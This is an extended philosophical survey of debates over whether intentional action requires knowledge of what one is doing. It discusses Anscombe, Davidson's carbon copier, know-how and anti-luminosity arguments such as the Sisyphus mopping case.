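It doesn't seem ad hoc to me, since nobody knows anything about the future when it could easily turn out otherwise. Cognitivists say that intending involves believing, but they need not say that the belief always amounts to knowledge. So Levy hasn't shown that cognitivism gets foreknowledge wrong. But the argument does show that identifying an intention with a belief explains only why Ruth has a belief about her walk. Something else has to explain why that belief is knowledge.

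Levy also questions whether she must have the belief. Cognitivists point out that "I am going to the shop" can express either an intention or a belief. Levy replies that someone who says it may merely suggest that they expect to succeed, and that their intention need not imply this expectation. It sounds reasonable to say, "I intend to scale this mountain, but I suspect I might not make it." Grice's concert-goer may therefore have misled his friend without misdescribing his intention.

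### What is up to the agent

The answers so far try to justify Ruth's belief by finding something that makes her success likely. Berislav Marušić denies that she needs this. In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), he holds that people can form a "practical belief" about what they will do without knowing that their intention will be effective, as long as they know that carrying it out is up to them.

In *Intending is Believing*, Marušić and Schwenkler argue that an intention is a belief based on practical reasoning. They borrow Anscombe's example of someone who says "I am going to fail this exam." He may say it because he hasn't studied, or because he means to fail on purpose, perhaps to impress someone. He believes in both cases that he will fail, but in the first he is trying to predict the result correctly, and in the second he is deciding it. If the result were up to him and he relied only on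 evidence to judge whether he would fail, he would be evading a decision.

Likewise, Ruth's reason for believing that she will walk to the shop is that walking there seems worthwhile, not that the belief would be useful. Marušić and Schwenkler agree that usefulness is a bad reason to believe anything. Evidence still matters to her. If she learns that the shop is shut, walking there no longer seems worthwhile. If she learns that the walk is harder than she thought, she may decide to wear better shoes, whereas someone merely predicting her walk would become less confident of it. Only evidence that she can't get there requires her to doubt that she will.

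This account is entirely non-observational, and it is closer to Anscombe's than Velleman's is because it gives practical reasoning a form of its own. But it has trouble explaining why the agent's belief counts as knowledge. Suppose Ruth has resolved every morning for a month to walk to the shop, and has taken the car each time. Today she resolves again. Walking is worthwhile and entirely up to her, so she may believe that she will walk. Marušić and Schwenkler can say that treating her record as decisive would be bad faith, since she is free to break with it. That seems a good defence of her resolving to walk, and perhaps of her believing that she will. But even if she does walk today, it would be odd to say that she knew she would. To explain why she knows on a more ordinary morning, we seem to need to appeal again to her reliability or her know-how.

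Clark accepts much of this view but denies that intentions are beliefs. If Ruth intends to sleep in the parlour and ends up in the attic, her belief about where she would sleep was false, but it is odd to call her intention false. Clark still holds that she can't have the intention without the belief, though the belief is not part of the intention. Similarly, nothing can be a planet (in the usual sense) unless it orbits a star, but the star is not part of the planet.

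Clark also argues that believing you will do something is not enough for intending to do it. Paul had imagined a woman who decides, for excellent reasons, to end a love affair. She believes that she will, but her passion is so strong that she was never going to do it. Clark concludes that she has the belief but not the intention, because intending to do something also requires being headed towards doing it.

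The belief Clark has in mind is a "directive" answer to the question of what one will do, meaning an answer that aims to make itself true rather than to report a settled truth. A boxer who wonders how long she will last may conclude from her record that she will go down in the third round, or she may give a directive answer by taking a bribe and deciding to go down then. Paul objects that if such a belief isn't inferred from the intention, it has no support. Clark answers that the advantages of the action support it, and that this is the kind of support that suits such a belief.

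A directive belief is non-observational because it doesn't rest on evidence. But Clark allows that a person can have a directive belief that they will do something while having no ordinary predictive opinion about whether they will. An example is Bratman's forgetful cyclist, who intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home. If asked whether he will stop, he might say, "That's the plan," but we wouldn't usually say that he *knows* he will. So Clark can maintain that intending always involves belief, but only by allowing beliefs that fall well short of explaining practical knowledge.

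### Knowing without believing

Lucy Campbell, in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, rejects the assumption, shared by everyone so far, that if Ruth knows she is walking to the shop, she believes it. If Ruth's knowledge involves no belief, she can't be guilty of wishful thinking, because she has not formed a belief that needed evidence.

Campbell starts from John Hyman's account of knowledge as an ability. According to Hyman, a person knows a fact if and only if that fact can be their reason for doing, believing, wanting or doubting something. In Hyman's supporting example, a man thinks he is watching the Wimbledon final and sees McEnroe win. The cameras have failed and he is watching last year's match, but McEnroe is winning this year's too. The man infers that his brother has won a bet. His reason was only that he *believed* McEnroe is champion, and it seems wrong to say that his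 reason was the fact itself. This matches our judgment that he doesn't know that McEnroe is champion.

Campbell suggests that the ability to use facts as reasons usually comes from our beliefs but can also come from our intentions, just as a dog and a snake can both swim despite having very different bodies. If someone asks Ruth why she is looking for her purse, she can say, "Because I'm walking to the shop," using the fact that she is walking there as a reason. If the person then asks why she is going, she will mention the bread, not evidence that she is on her way. Campbell takes this to show that she expresses her knowledge by expressing an intention.

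Campbell finds further support in what people say when they fail to do what they intended. Someone who is wrong about an ordinary fact can explain what they had believed, but someone whose action goes wrong explains what they had intended. Suppose a woman on her way to a bar meets her housemate, starts chatting and absent-mindedly walks home with her. When the friend waiting at the bar calls, the woman can't sensibly say that she had believed she was going to the bar because all the evidence pointed that way. She says that she *meant* to go.

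Of these accounts, Campbell's fits Anscombe's best. It treats Ruth's knowledge as non-observational and explains why it differs from other knowledge. Evidence serves to bring a belief into line with the facts. Ruth doesn't need evidence to have an intention, because an intention sets a standard that her action has to meet.

However, an agent who fails may be left with a mistaken belief as well as an unfulfilled intention. If Ruth takes a wrong turning and ends up at the station, she may well say, "I thought I was walking to the shop." Campbell can allow for this, because Anscombe held that a successful agent has both practical and speculative knowledge of the action, and an agent who goes wrong may lose both. But if agents normally have the belief as well as the intention, it is harder to show that the intention is what enables them to use the fact as a reason.

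A further question is when an intention gives someone this ability. Ruth intends to walk to the shop whether or not the road is open, and if it is open only by a fluke, she seems no better placed than the man watching last year's tennis. Campbell doesn't try to state the conditions in general, and points out that many philosophers doubt anyone can do so for belief either. That is a fair reply, but it leaves an account that explains what kind of knowledge Ruth has and not when she has it. Some critics of Hyman say that his theory is too generous to people who are right in surroundings where they could easily have been wrong. Campbell is not persuaded by them, but the man who happens to choose the only working pump is in such surroundings. He can say that he is staying where he is because he is replenishing the water supply, and that sounds like a perfectly good reason.

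## Acting intentionally while unsure of success

Davidson twice described the man making carbon copies in the 1970s. In the fuller version, Davidson is the copier. He presses hard on a stack of paper, intending to produce ten legible copies, and neither knows nor believes "with any confidence" that he is succeeding. But if he *is* producing ten, he says, he is certainly doing it intentionally. The example was very influential. According to Özaltun, philosophers for a while gave up trying to understand intentional action through what agents know.

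Davidson was arguing against a weaker claim than Anscombe's, as Piñeros Glasscock points out in *Practical Knowledge and Luminosity*. His target was the view that anyone who acts with an intention *believes* they are doing what they intend. As an argument against the knowledge requirement, it goes like this:

1. The copier is making ten copies intentionally.
2. He does not believe that he is making ten copies.
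3. Nobody knows something without believing it.
4. So the copier is intentionally making ten copies without knowing that he is.

Premise 3 matters least to the dispute, which is mainly about premises 1 and 2. Some philosophers think that people can know things they don't believe, as when a nervous student keeps giving the right dates but thinks she is guessing. Campbell also thinks that agents can know what they are doing through their intentions, without belief. But Davidson could drop the premise and just say that the copier doesn't know. Unlike the student, who once learned the dates, the copier has never learned anything about the tenth sheet.

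Setiya gives the example of a patient recovering from paralysis, who is slowly regaining movement in his hand and isn't sure that he can clench his fist yet. He tries to do it behind his back, under an anaesthetic, so that he can neither see nor feel the result, and the fist closes. He may not believe that he is clenching it, but he intended to, and he seems to be doing it intentionally. Some philosophers require only that agents know *some* description of what they are doing. The copier meets this requirement because he knows that he is pressing on some paper. The patient knows only that he is trying, so his example threatens the weaker requirement as well.

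### Intending only to try

Harman and Velleman suggest that people with such doubts intend only to *try*. The copier has no doubt that he is trying to make ten copies, so he believes he is doing what he intends.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention raises two difficulties for this suggestion. First, if the tenth sheet turns out blank, the copier has tried, but he would hardly say that he did what he intended. Second, a man who means to post his bills on the way to work, but knows how forgetful he is, may doubt that he will even try.

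The suggestion also leaves premise 1 alone, which is about what the copier *does* intentionally. To reject premise 1, a defender of the knowledge requirement would have to add that people intend whatever they do intentionally. Bratman calls this the Simple View and thinks it is false. Suppose a player aims at two targets at once, knowing that the game won't let her hit both. If she hits one, she hits it intentionally. But it would be irrational to intend to hit both when she knows she can't, and she has no more reason to intend to hit one than the other. Bratman concludes that she intends only to try for each. If so, people can do intentionally what they only intend to try to do, and the copier may be doing this. Someone could save the Simple View by saying that the player may reasonably intend to hit each target. But then people can intend to do things they don't expect to manage, and there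 is no longer any reason to deny that the copier intends to make ten copies.

### What is true before the last copy

A better reply to Davidson relies on the progressive, the verb form in "he is making ten copies". Kevin Falvey pointed out that the progressive is *open* and *broad*. It is open because "Ruth was walking to the shop" can be true even if she turned back at the corner, and broad because "Ruth is walking to the shop" can be true even while she takes a detour.

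Michael Thompson and Ben Wolfson apply this to the copier. Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, distinguishes two versions of the example. In "Mundane Copier", the man does what people normally did with carbon paper. He writes on the full stack, checks how far the mark has gone, takes out the good copies and writes again on the rest. In "Desperate Copier", he gets only one attempt. Here is how each might go:

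| Time | Several attempts | One attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | He writes on the full stack, and the mark reaches only the seventh sheet. He is making ten copies and knows it. | He writes on the full stack, and the mark reaches the tenth sheet. He is making ten copies but doesn't know it. |
| 9:01 | He finds three blank sheets. He is still making ten copies. | Someone takes the stack away before he can look. |
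| 9:03 | He writes again on the three sheets that remain. | He is still wondering whether it worked. |
| 9:05 | He has made ten copies. | A colleague tells him that all ten are legible. |

The man with several attempts can doubt that the mark is going all the way through without doubting that he is making ten copies. Will Small observes that when the man finds the blank sheets, he learns that he hasn't finished yet, not that he has failed. So premise 2 is false of the man, and Davidson was wrong to think that someone who doesn't know he is succeeding can't know what he is doing.

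This defence shows that the agent knows what is under way, but not that he knows ten copies will ever exist. Thompson welcomes this limit and says that practical knowledge lasts only while the action is unfinished. Özaltun regards that as another retreat from Anscombe, whose director of building works can say what the house *is like* as well as that it is going up.

The defence does not work for the one-attempt version because the progressive is true of only some uncompleted processes. In Piñeros Glasscock's illustration, a stone may be rolling to the bottom of a hill even if somebody stops it halfway. But if I flick it just hard enough to move it a few centimetres, it was never rolling to the bottom. Likewise, a man who presses too lightly and has no second chance is not making ten copies, because what he is doing doesn't lead to ten copies even though nothing has interrupted him. He can't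 tell whether he is pressing hard enough, and Thompson and Small accept that he doesn't know he is making ten copies unless he knows that the mark is going through.

The patient's fist raises the same problem. Clenching a fist takes only a moment, and he has no way to check the result and adjust, so it is hard to defend the claim that he knows he is on the way to clenching it. If his nerves are not yet working, he isn't on the way to clenching anything, unless being "on the way" requires only trying. In that case, to say he knows he is on the way is only to say he knows he is trying.

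### Means, ends and accidents

Small and Wolfson also use the progressive to argue *for* the knowledge requirement. As Piñeros Glasscock reconstructs their argument, it begins with processes in general. The stone is rolling to the bottom if it will be no accident when it gets there, meaning that it will get there unless something interferes. Intentional action is special because the agent's own grasp of means and ends explains why success will be no accident. The copier is pressing hard to mark every sheet, and he will lift the corner to find any blanks. This order of means and ends determines what he should do next and what counts as interference. Small identifies it with the order that Anscombe's question "Why?" brings out, and Wolfson identifies it with a plan in Bratman's sense.

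An agent who grasps this order thinks of what he is doing as making ten copies. He is making them, so the thought is true. Its truth is no accident, because he is using his know-how to carry out the plan. Small and Wolfson conclude that he knows what he is doing.

Wolfson gives an example to support the demand for a non-accidental connection. A gunman who wants to kill someone fires at one person, and another dies of a heart attack on hearing the shot. The gunman wanted a death and his shot caused one, but he didn't kill the second person intentionally, because that death did not carry out his plan.

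The gunman example shows that an agent's *success* must not be accidental. The argument also requires that the agent's *belief* not be true by accident, which is a separate requirement. The man who happened to choose the only pump that supplies the house pumps skilfully and according to plan, but he could easily have been wrong about where the water was going. Piñeros Glasscock, who presents the argument sympathetically, also ultimately denies that the connection it describes is enough for knowledge.

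### Buying a lottery ticket

Thompson and Small respond to the case of the one-attempt copier by denying premise 1. Thompson says that for this copier "the making of the inscription is like the buying of a lottery ticket". We can call his success intentional if we like, but it isn't what Anscombe's book is about. Small doubts that such a man can even intend to make ten copies at once, though he can try and hope to succeed. According to *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action* (Shepherd and Carter 2022), Small compares him to someone slow and untrained who attempts a four-minute mile.

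Philosophers on both sides agree that luck can stop a success from being intentional. Someone who pulls the lever of a slot machine to win the jackpot, and wins it, hasn't won it intentionally. In another of Kirley's examples, even a strong applicant doesn't get into medical school intentionally, because so much depends on who else applies. Thompson and Small have a reason to add the one-attempt copier to this group because, like the ticket buyer, he doesn't know whether what he is doing is enough. He also knows that he can do nothing more if it isn't, whereas the man with several attempts can press again.

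Wolfson accepts that on this view people do fewer things intentionally than most of us think. Piñeros Glasscock thinks the dispute has reached an impasse. Surveys suggest that people generally say the one-attempt copier acts intentionally, but a philosopher with a good general argument may set aside intuitions about odd cases, as those who hold that knowledge requires belief do with the case of the nervous student.

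### Degrees and exceptions

One could instead admit that the copier and the patient act intentionally without knowing what they are doing, and weaken the requirement to fit them. Setiya's weaker claim, that forming an intention need only raise a person's confidence, fits both men. The copier, for example, is more confident of making ten copies than he was before he decided to make them. But buying a lottery ticket also makes people more confident that they will win, so the claim doesn't help explain why the copier differs from the ticket buyer. Setiya could reply that he meant only to state what intending requires, not what is enough for acting intentionally.

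Setiya's view of the will as a capacity for knowledge, which David Pears held earlier, also allows for the patient's case, since an obstacle such as the anaesthetic can leave him with only a partial belief. In his later guide to *Intention*, Schwenkler similarly describes an "unfavorable situation", in which a person's power to do something is reliable enough for them to do it intentionally but not for them to know that they are doing it. Schwenkler thinks such situations are unusual and take some ingenuity to invent. Shepherd and Carter think they are common, and mention skilled athletes who often fail. Either way, anyone who gives this reply accepts Davidson's conclusion. They can still claim that agents know what they are doing when nothing gets in their way, but people can also act intentionally when something does.

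### Flukes and surprises

Kirley thinks the lottery comparison confuses success that is a fluke with success that merely surprises the agent. Suppose you name a number from one to six, then roll a die, and you win unless your number comes up. You will probably win and won't be surprised if you do, but you won't have won intentionally. A dancer who has mastered a difficult step in practice, on the other hand, may be so nervous at the recital that she greatly overestimates the risk of a mistake. If the step goes well, she may be surprised, but she still performs it fully intentionally.

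On Kirley's account, a success is a fluke if it does not come from know-how, and people can do something intentionally only if they know how to do it. Nobody knows how to win a fair lottery, and people who buy tickets know this. The one-attempt copier may well know how to make ten copies at once without knowing *that* he knows how. If so, his success shows an ability he could use again. Kirley suspects Thompson and Small of tacitly assuming that anyone who knows how to do something is at least in a position to know that they know how.

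Kirley's counterexample to this assumption is Michelle, a pianist who hasn't practised for a long time. She wonders whether she still knows how to play the *Moonlight Sonata*, sits down at the piano to find out, and plays it through. In doing so, she exercises the know-how she doubted she had.

A defender of the progressive might answer that at each moment Michelle knows she can play the notes she is playing, and that she learns only at the end that she can play the whole piece. But she might reach for a chord, feel that something is wrong and brace herself for a discord that never comes. She then finds out by listening that she has played the right notes. A deaf pianist might play just as skilfully and have to wait for a friend to tell her that the notes were right. Kirley concludes that this kind of knowledge comes from observation and can't be a condition of using one's know-how.

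Kirley decides whether the copier has the relevant know-how by using Gilbert Ryle's idea that we can judge how intelligently a person chooses a method and carries it out. Peter, playing a chess endgame against the clock, remembers that one of two procedures will force checkmate, but not which. He picks one arbitrarily, and it works. His choice showed no intelligence, so he hasn't checkmated his opponent intentionally. The copier's choice is not arbitrary, because pressing hard on the whole stack is the sensible thing to do if there is time for only one attempt. He also writes with the same skill he would use to make two copies or five. Making all ten *in one go* is not part of his goal. If he learned afterwards that he'd had time for more attempts, he might wish he had known earlier and saved himself the worry.

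I think this is a good answer to the lottery comparison. The copier can improve his chances by how he writes, whereas the ticket buyer has no skill to apply. Having only one attempt doesn't make the copier's skilled effort a gamble. It doesn't follow that every one-attempt copier acts intentionally. A man who has never got a mark past the sixth sheet and for once reaches the tenth is more like Small's untrained runner. But Kirley needs only some copiers who succeed through know-how, because Thompson and Small's argument would imply that none of them acts intentionally.

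Kirley adds that the knowledge the copier lacks would not explain his success even if he had it. A professional pianist's knowledge that she can play the sonata explains why she accepts an invitation to give a recital, but not why she plays the right notes. One exception is a teacher who demonstrates the piece to a student. She needs to know that she can play it, since otherwise she is leaving it to luck whether she helps or hinders the student. Kirley allows that there may be practical knowledge, but concludes that it can't be the ordinary kind, which a lack of confidence rules out.

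### Can know-how take the place of knowledge?

Know-how explains why the copier's success is no accident, but it doesn't explain why he can answer the question "Why?". Imagine a pianist who plays a familiar tune while deep in conversation, without any idea that she is playing it. She is doing something she knows how to do, but by Anscombe's test she isn't playing the tune intentionally. Kirley could say that she isn't really exercising know-how, because she hasn't chosen what to play with any goal in mind. That may be right, but then know-how can account for intentional action only in someone who has some conception of what they are doing.

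Philosophers also dispute whether intentional action always requires know-how. Mondaca (2026), in *Acción intencional y saber-cómo*, starts from Anscombe and argues that it doesn't. Improvising at the piano and drinking water when thirsty are both intentional, but Mondaca counts only the first as an exercise of know-how, which people acquire through training and which has standards of correct performance. Pavese would say that both involve know-how and that the improviser is also *skilful*. Mondaca objects that this only replaces the original question with the question of how skill is related to intentional action.

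A good deal seems to depend on how broadly we use the word "know-how", although Mondaca denies that the disagreement is just about terminology. Small children have to learn to drink from a cup, and if that counts as know-how, drinking water is no counterexample to Kirley. The patient's case is harder to account for, whether we use the word broadly or narrowly. It would be odd to say that paralysis made him forget how to clench his fist, or that he has since learned how again. He has regained the power to move his hand, and without that power he could not have clenched his fist despite knowing how.

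Mondaca also denies that Anscombe's practical knowledge is a kind of know-how, whereas Kirley reads it as know-how shown in action. For Mondaca, it is present in all intentional action, skilled or not, and involves a basic awareness that one is the person acting and has to answer for it. Mondaca draws here on the philosopher Shaun Gallagher's "minimal self", an immediate sense of being the one who is moving or thinking. The copier and the patient presumably both have such awareness. But the copier can't know from it whether the mark has reached the tenth sheet, nor can the patient know whether his fist has closed, and Anscombe thought that agents know what is actually happening.

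## The argument from gradual change

Philosophers who rely on intuitions about the one-attempt copier can keep disagreeing about him, so Piñeros Glasscock tries to refute the knowledge requirement from general principles about knowledge. He adapts an argument that Timothy Williamson gave in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) against luminous conditions. A condition is *luminous* if whoever is in it is in a position to know that they are. Williamson argues that even feeling cold, which seems as good a candidate as any, is not luminous. In his example, someone is freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and is hot by noon, and pays attention all morning to how they feel. Shortly before they stop feeling cold, they may still correctly believe that they feel cold, but they could so easily have been wrong that they don't know it. Williamson concludes that only trivial conditions, if any, are luminous.

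### Sisyphus and the mop

Hades notices that the floors of the Underworld are filthy and gives Sisyphus a mop in place of his rock. Sisyphus has to use water from the river Acheron, which is clean at noon but gradually gets dirtier, until by midnight it is much dirtier than the floors. He will suffer at midnight if he stops while the water is still clean enough to clean the floors, or if he continues once it is dirtier than they are. He is very good at mopping, knows it, and concentrates the whole time. At noon he is certain that he is cleaning the floors. His confidence gradually fades, and on days when he defies Hades and mops until midnight, he ends up certain that he is making them dirtier.

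The argument has two premises:

- Whoever does A intentionally knows that they are doing A intentionally.
- If Sisyphus knows at one moment that he is intentionally cleaning the floors, then he is still intentionally cleaning them a moment later.

The second premise applies the general idea that knowledge leaves a *margin for error*, so that what someone knows also holds in cases very similar to their own. Piñeros Glasscock divides the day into milliseconds, but seconds will do. There are 43,200 of them between noon and midnight, and Sisyphus can't detect any change in what he is doing from one to the next. The derivation begins like this:

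1. At noon, Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floors.
2. So at noon he knows that he is intentionally cleaning them (by the first premise).
3. So one second after noon he is intentionally cleaning them (by the second premise).
4. So one second after noon he knows that he is intentionally cleaning them (by the first premise).
5. So two seconds after noon he is intentionally cleaning them (by the second premise).

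If we apply both premises 43,200 times, we conclude that Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floors at midnight, with water dirtier than the floors. This conclusion is false, so at least one premise must be false, and Piñeros Glasscock rejects the first.

A defender of the first premise might appeal to the progressive and say that Sisyphus is still cleaning the floors at midnight, though unsuccessfully. Piñeros Glasscock replies that someone in a desert, many kilometres from the nearest road, can't be crossing a road, whatever they intend. In *Action and Luminosity*, an earlier version of the argument on the Blog of the APA, he imagined a protester called Elizabeth (presumably an allusion to Anscombe's protest against Truman's honorary degree) who shouts her objections at a ceremony honouring someone who has committed genocide. Guards drag her to a cell several miles away, where she keeps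 shouting. By then she isn't making herself heard by the audience, even unsuccessfully.

### Is it only the paradox of the heap?

Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet if we keep removing grains, no heap remains. Philosophers disagree about where this reasoning goes wrong, but hardly anyone concludes that there are no heaps. If the argument about Sisyphus were just another case of this paradox, we could learn nothing about knowledge from it.

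Unlike the premise about grains, the margin-for-error premise allows for a sharp boundary. Suppose that 6:59:59 is the last second at which Sisyphus is cleaning the floors. Then it is false that whenever he is cleaning them at one second, he is cleaning them at the next. But the margin-for-error premise can still be true if he doesn't *know* at 6:59:59 that he is cleaning them. We get something like the premise about grains only by adding the disputed claim that whenever he is cleaning them, he knows that he is.

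Piñeros Glasscock supports the margin for error on the grounds that knowledge can't be true by accident. He uses a standard example, a field with many fake barns and one real one. Someone who points at the real one and says "That's a barn" is right but doesn't seem to know it, because they would have said the same about the fakes. (He admits that surveys have found people's intuitions about this less firm than philosophers supposed.) Similarly, if Sisyphus still thinks at seven o'clock that he is cleaning the floors, he was right a second earlier only because the water had not quite turned.

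Sisyphus lacks knowledge only near the boundary, and at two in the afternoon he may know what he is doing. A follower of Anscombe could also point out that, by the same reasoning, people don't always know when they are in pain. It might seem enough to know our actions as well as we know our pains, but that would mean giving up the claim that *everyone* who acts intentionally knows what they are doing. Piñeros Glasscock suggests such a looser connection between intentional action and knowledge. Like Setiya, he compares the will to perception, which can fail to give us knowledge in bad conditions, as when a person in the field of fakes sees a real barn without knowing that it is one.

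### Knowing only that one is cleaning

Beddor and Pavese, in *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*, object that if the requirement holds only in normal conditions, we can't use it to decide whether people act intentionally in abnormal ones. They prefer a weaker requirement that has no exceptions, namely that people who do A intentionally must know that they are doing A. Pavese also defends this requirement on her own.

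The step from line 3 to line 4 then fails. From line 1 we can infer only that Sisyphus knows at noon that he is cleaning the floors, and the margin for error implies only that he is cleaning them one second later. The requirement applies only to intentional actions, so to conclude that he also *knows* this one second later, we would need him to be cleaning the floors intentionally then. We can no longer infer that he is, so the argument establishes nothing about what he is doing more than one second after noon.

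This reply has an odd consequence, which Beddor and Pavese accept. There will be a last second at which Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floors. A second later he will still be cleaning them, but not intentionally, because he no longer knows that he is cleaning them. Yet he may be mopping with the same skill and for the same purpose as before. To restore line 4, a critic only has to claim that Sisyphus cleans the floors intentionally that afternoon for as long as he is trying to clean them and the water is clean enough, not that everybody who cleans a floor does so intentionally. The critic's claim seems true. Beddor and Pavese would answer that Sisyphus no longer controls whether he is cleaning the floors, but this answer depends on their view that control requires knowledge.

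Pavese has another reason for preferring the weaker requirement. Mary is a basketball player, and Sara, a neurosurgeon and fan, has put a control device in her head. If Sara predicts that Mary will miss, she will switch on the device, which will take over Mary's movements but leave Mary feeling in control. Mary knows all this. She takes a shot, and the device stays off. Pavese holds that Mary shoots intentionally and knows that she is shooting, but doesn't know that she is shooting *intentionally*, because for all she knows the device is on.

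The example works only if Mary would still be taking a shot with the device on. One could say instead that the device would be throwing the ball with Mary's arms, like the machine that moves the patient's arm in Speaks's example. In that case, Mary doesn't know that she is shooting either. If she is still shooting intentionally, she is a counterexample to Pavese's own requirement.

It is also unclear whether Anscombe held the weaker requirement. In *Essentially Intentional Action*, Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis cite an argument by Tomlinson that she held the stronger one. On this reading, people who do A intentionally know that they are doing it for some further end, for its own sake, or for no particular reason. For Anscombe, each of these implies that they are doing A intentionally.

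### Greeting, marrying and lying

Beddor and Pavese show that the argument also works against their weaker requirement if some actions are *essentially intentional*, meaning that people can do them only intentionally. Anscombe thought greeting, telephoning and marrying were such actions. Beddor and Pavese imagine Diogenes in the Underworld, where he has to greet new souls as they step off the ferry, one every minute from nine in the morning. His greetings gradually become feebler, and at midnight he doesn't greet the last soul at all.

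Suppose that greeting is essentially intentional. At 9:00 Diogenes is greeting someone, so he is doing it intentionally. By the weaker requirement, he therefore knows that he is greeting someone. By the margin for error, he is still greeting someone at 9:01, so he is doing that intentionally and knows it too. After 900 rounds of this reasoning, it follows that he is greeting someone at midnight, although by then he is ignoring that person. The same reasoning would apply to someone who gradually stopped paying, if nobody can pay unintentionally.

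Beddor and Pavese conclude that we must give up either the knowledge requirement or the claim that some actions are essentially intentional, and they give up the second. In their main example, Glen is in a country where people greet each other by waving the right hand, and waving the left is an insult. A mischievous taxi driver tells him the opposite. When Glen meets an acquaintance, he means to wave his left hand, mixes up left and right, and sees with dismay that he is waving his right. The acquaintance smiles and waves back. Glen has greeted him, but only by luck, so he hasn't done it intentionally. People also telephone others by accident when they sit on their phones, and the plot of Wilkie Collins's novel *Man and Wife* depends partly on whether a woman has accidentally married an acquaintance by spending a night under the same roof.

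They think Anscombe noticed something real but described it wrongly. Some actions always involve an *intention*, even though people don't always perform them intentionally. Someone who dangles a hook in the water and catches a fish has not been fishing unless they meant to catch one. But a person can have the right intention and fulfil it by luck, as Glen does.

This is a good reply about greeting and telephoning, but Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis have an example that doesn't depend on Anscombe's list. They argue that greeting someone *intentionally* is essentially intentional, and that the same is true of doing anything else intentionally. If they are right, someone who is intentionally cleaning a floor is also intentionally *cleaning it intentionally*. The weaker requirement then implies that this person knows they are cleaning it intentionally, so it implies the stronger requirement. Baron-Schmitt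 and Schultheis add that lying is essentially intentional because to lie is to assert something false intentionally.

Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis's evidence is that denials sound absurd. Someone can apologise for walking slowly by saying they hadn't realised how slowly they were going, but nobody says they meant to walk and had no idea they were walking intentionally. They also consider a man who wants to kill a dictator unintentionally. He puts a grenade in his backpack and takes a pill to make himself forget it, expecting to leave the bag near the dictator. The pill fails, and he puts the bag beside the dictator anyway. He had hoped not to kill intentionally, so it may look as though he kills the dictator intentionally but does not intend the killing to be intentional. They reply that once the pill had failed, he could kill the dictator only intentionally, and he chose to do so.

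That seems right about the assassin. The general case is harder to judge, because outside philosophy nobody talks about intentionally walking intentionally, and the sentences may sound absurd only because the second "intentionally" adds nothing. Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis think the two "intentionally"s may amount to one. In any case, they also reject the weaker requirement, partly because of cases like Schwenkler's unreliable pump. Piñeros Glasscock has since argued, in a paper whose abstract appears on PhilPeople, that his argument never depended on essentially intentional actions and can rest on a weaker premise.

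### Can thinking make it so?

One could also reject the margin for error. In *Luminosity Regained*, Berker argues that Williamson has not justified it. Williamson appeals to *safety*, the condition that people know something only if they could not easily have believed it falsely. Safety rules out nearby cases in which a person believes the same thing and is wrong, but not cases in which they have stopped believing it. To derive the margin for error from safety, we must also assume that if someone believes at one moment that they feel cold, they still believe it at the next. That assumption really is like the premise about grains, because by applying it repeatedly we could show that the person still believes they feel cold at noon, when they are hot.

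Berker adds that feeling cold and believing that one feels cold may be connected by nature. Perhaps people who have considered the matter as carefully as possible believe that they feel cold only when they do feel cold. There would then be no false belief in a similar case to make their true belief unsafe, and they could know that they feel cold until the moment they stop feeling cold. Berker doesn't prove that this connection exists, but argues that Williamson can't just assume it doesn't, since many who think feelings are luminous think so because they believe in such a connection.

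Berker's defence requires that nobody thinks they are doing something unless they are doing it. Anscombe held the converse, that nobody acts intentionally without thinking of what they are doing. The man who tells himself that he is pressing Button A while he presses Button B is a counterexample to the claim Berker needs.

The case of Sisyphus also doesn't need the step that Berker criticises. His belief that he is cleaning the floors must end before the cleaning does, after it, or in the same second. If the belief ends first, he spends some time cleaning without believing that he is. If it ends later, a false belief immediately follows his last true one, so the true one was unsafe. If they end together, that is a coincidence, and he would have been wrong if the water had been very slightly dirtier. So he cleans the floors for at least a moment without knowing that he is, unless he can know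 it without believing it or knowledge doesn't require safety.

A defender of Anscombe might answer that Sisyphus knows when he stops cleaning intentionally because he decides when to stop. Piñeros Glasscock replies by changing Anscombe's example of the man who directs a building he can't see. Suppose the electrician follows orders competently, but all the other workers ignore or bungle theirs. When the director tells the electrician to wire a room, he correctly believes that she is wiring it. But he would have believed the same about the others and been wrong, so he doesn't know that she is. The director doesn't find out who will obey an order by giving it, just as Sisyphus doesn't find out how dirty the water is by deciding to mop.

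The guarantee Berker needs is more plausible for *trying*. In the Blog of the APA's *Comment on "Action and Luminosity"*, Antonia Peacocke suggests that anyone who believes they are trying to do something is trying to do it. Piñeros Glasscock admits that his argument is weaker here, but he doubts the suggestion. A man may believe he was trying to help a friend, then discover in psychoanalysis that he was trying to hurt him. Trying also takes a certain commitment, which can fade. Suppose an exhausted woman lies in bed and has to keep moving her finger for as long as she can. As she dozes off, her effort fades into an idle wish. Just before that happens, she may still be trying without knowing it.

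## Control, luck and the standard for knowledge

Even if Sisyphus cleans the floors for a moment without knowing it, there may still be a general reason why people who act intentionally know what they are doing. Several philosophers look for that reason in the difference between intentional success and luck. Beddor and Pavese argue that control is what rules out luck, and that control consists in a kind of knowledge:

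1. Whoever does A intentionally is in control of doing A.
2. A person is in control of doing A if and only if they know that they are doing A, and they know this by exercising their know-how.
3. So whoever does A intentionally knows that they are doing A.

The first premise explains why Davidson's nervous climber doesn't let go intentionally, since he has no control over his grip. It also explains why lucky guesses aren't intentional successes. Suppose Fred can stop a nuclear reactor from exploding only by entering a ten-digit code, which he doesn't know. He types the first ten digits that come into his head, and they are correct. Fred doesn't enter the correct code intentionally, because he has no control over whether his digits are the right ones.

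The second premise needs more support, because control might just be the ability to adjust what one is doing so that it goes to plan. Beddor and Pavese reply that nobody can make such adjustments without monitoring their action, and that monitoring it successfully means knowing what one is doing. They also argue that a true belief held for good reasons would not be enough. In one example, Artemis shoots at a papier-mâché statue that looks like a deer, and her arrow passes through it and hits a real deer behind it. She believes with good reason that she is shooting a deer, and she is, but she doesn't know it, and she doesn't shoot the deer intentionally.

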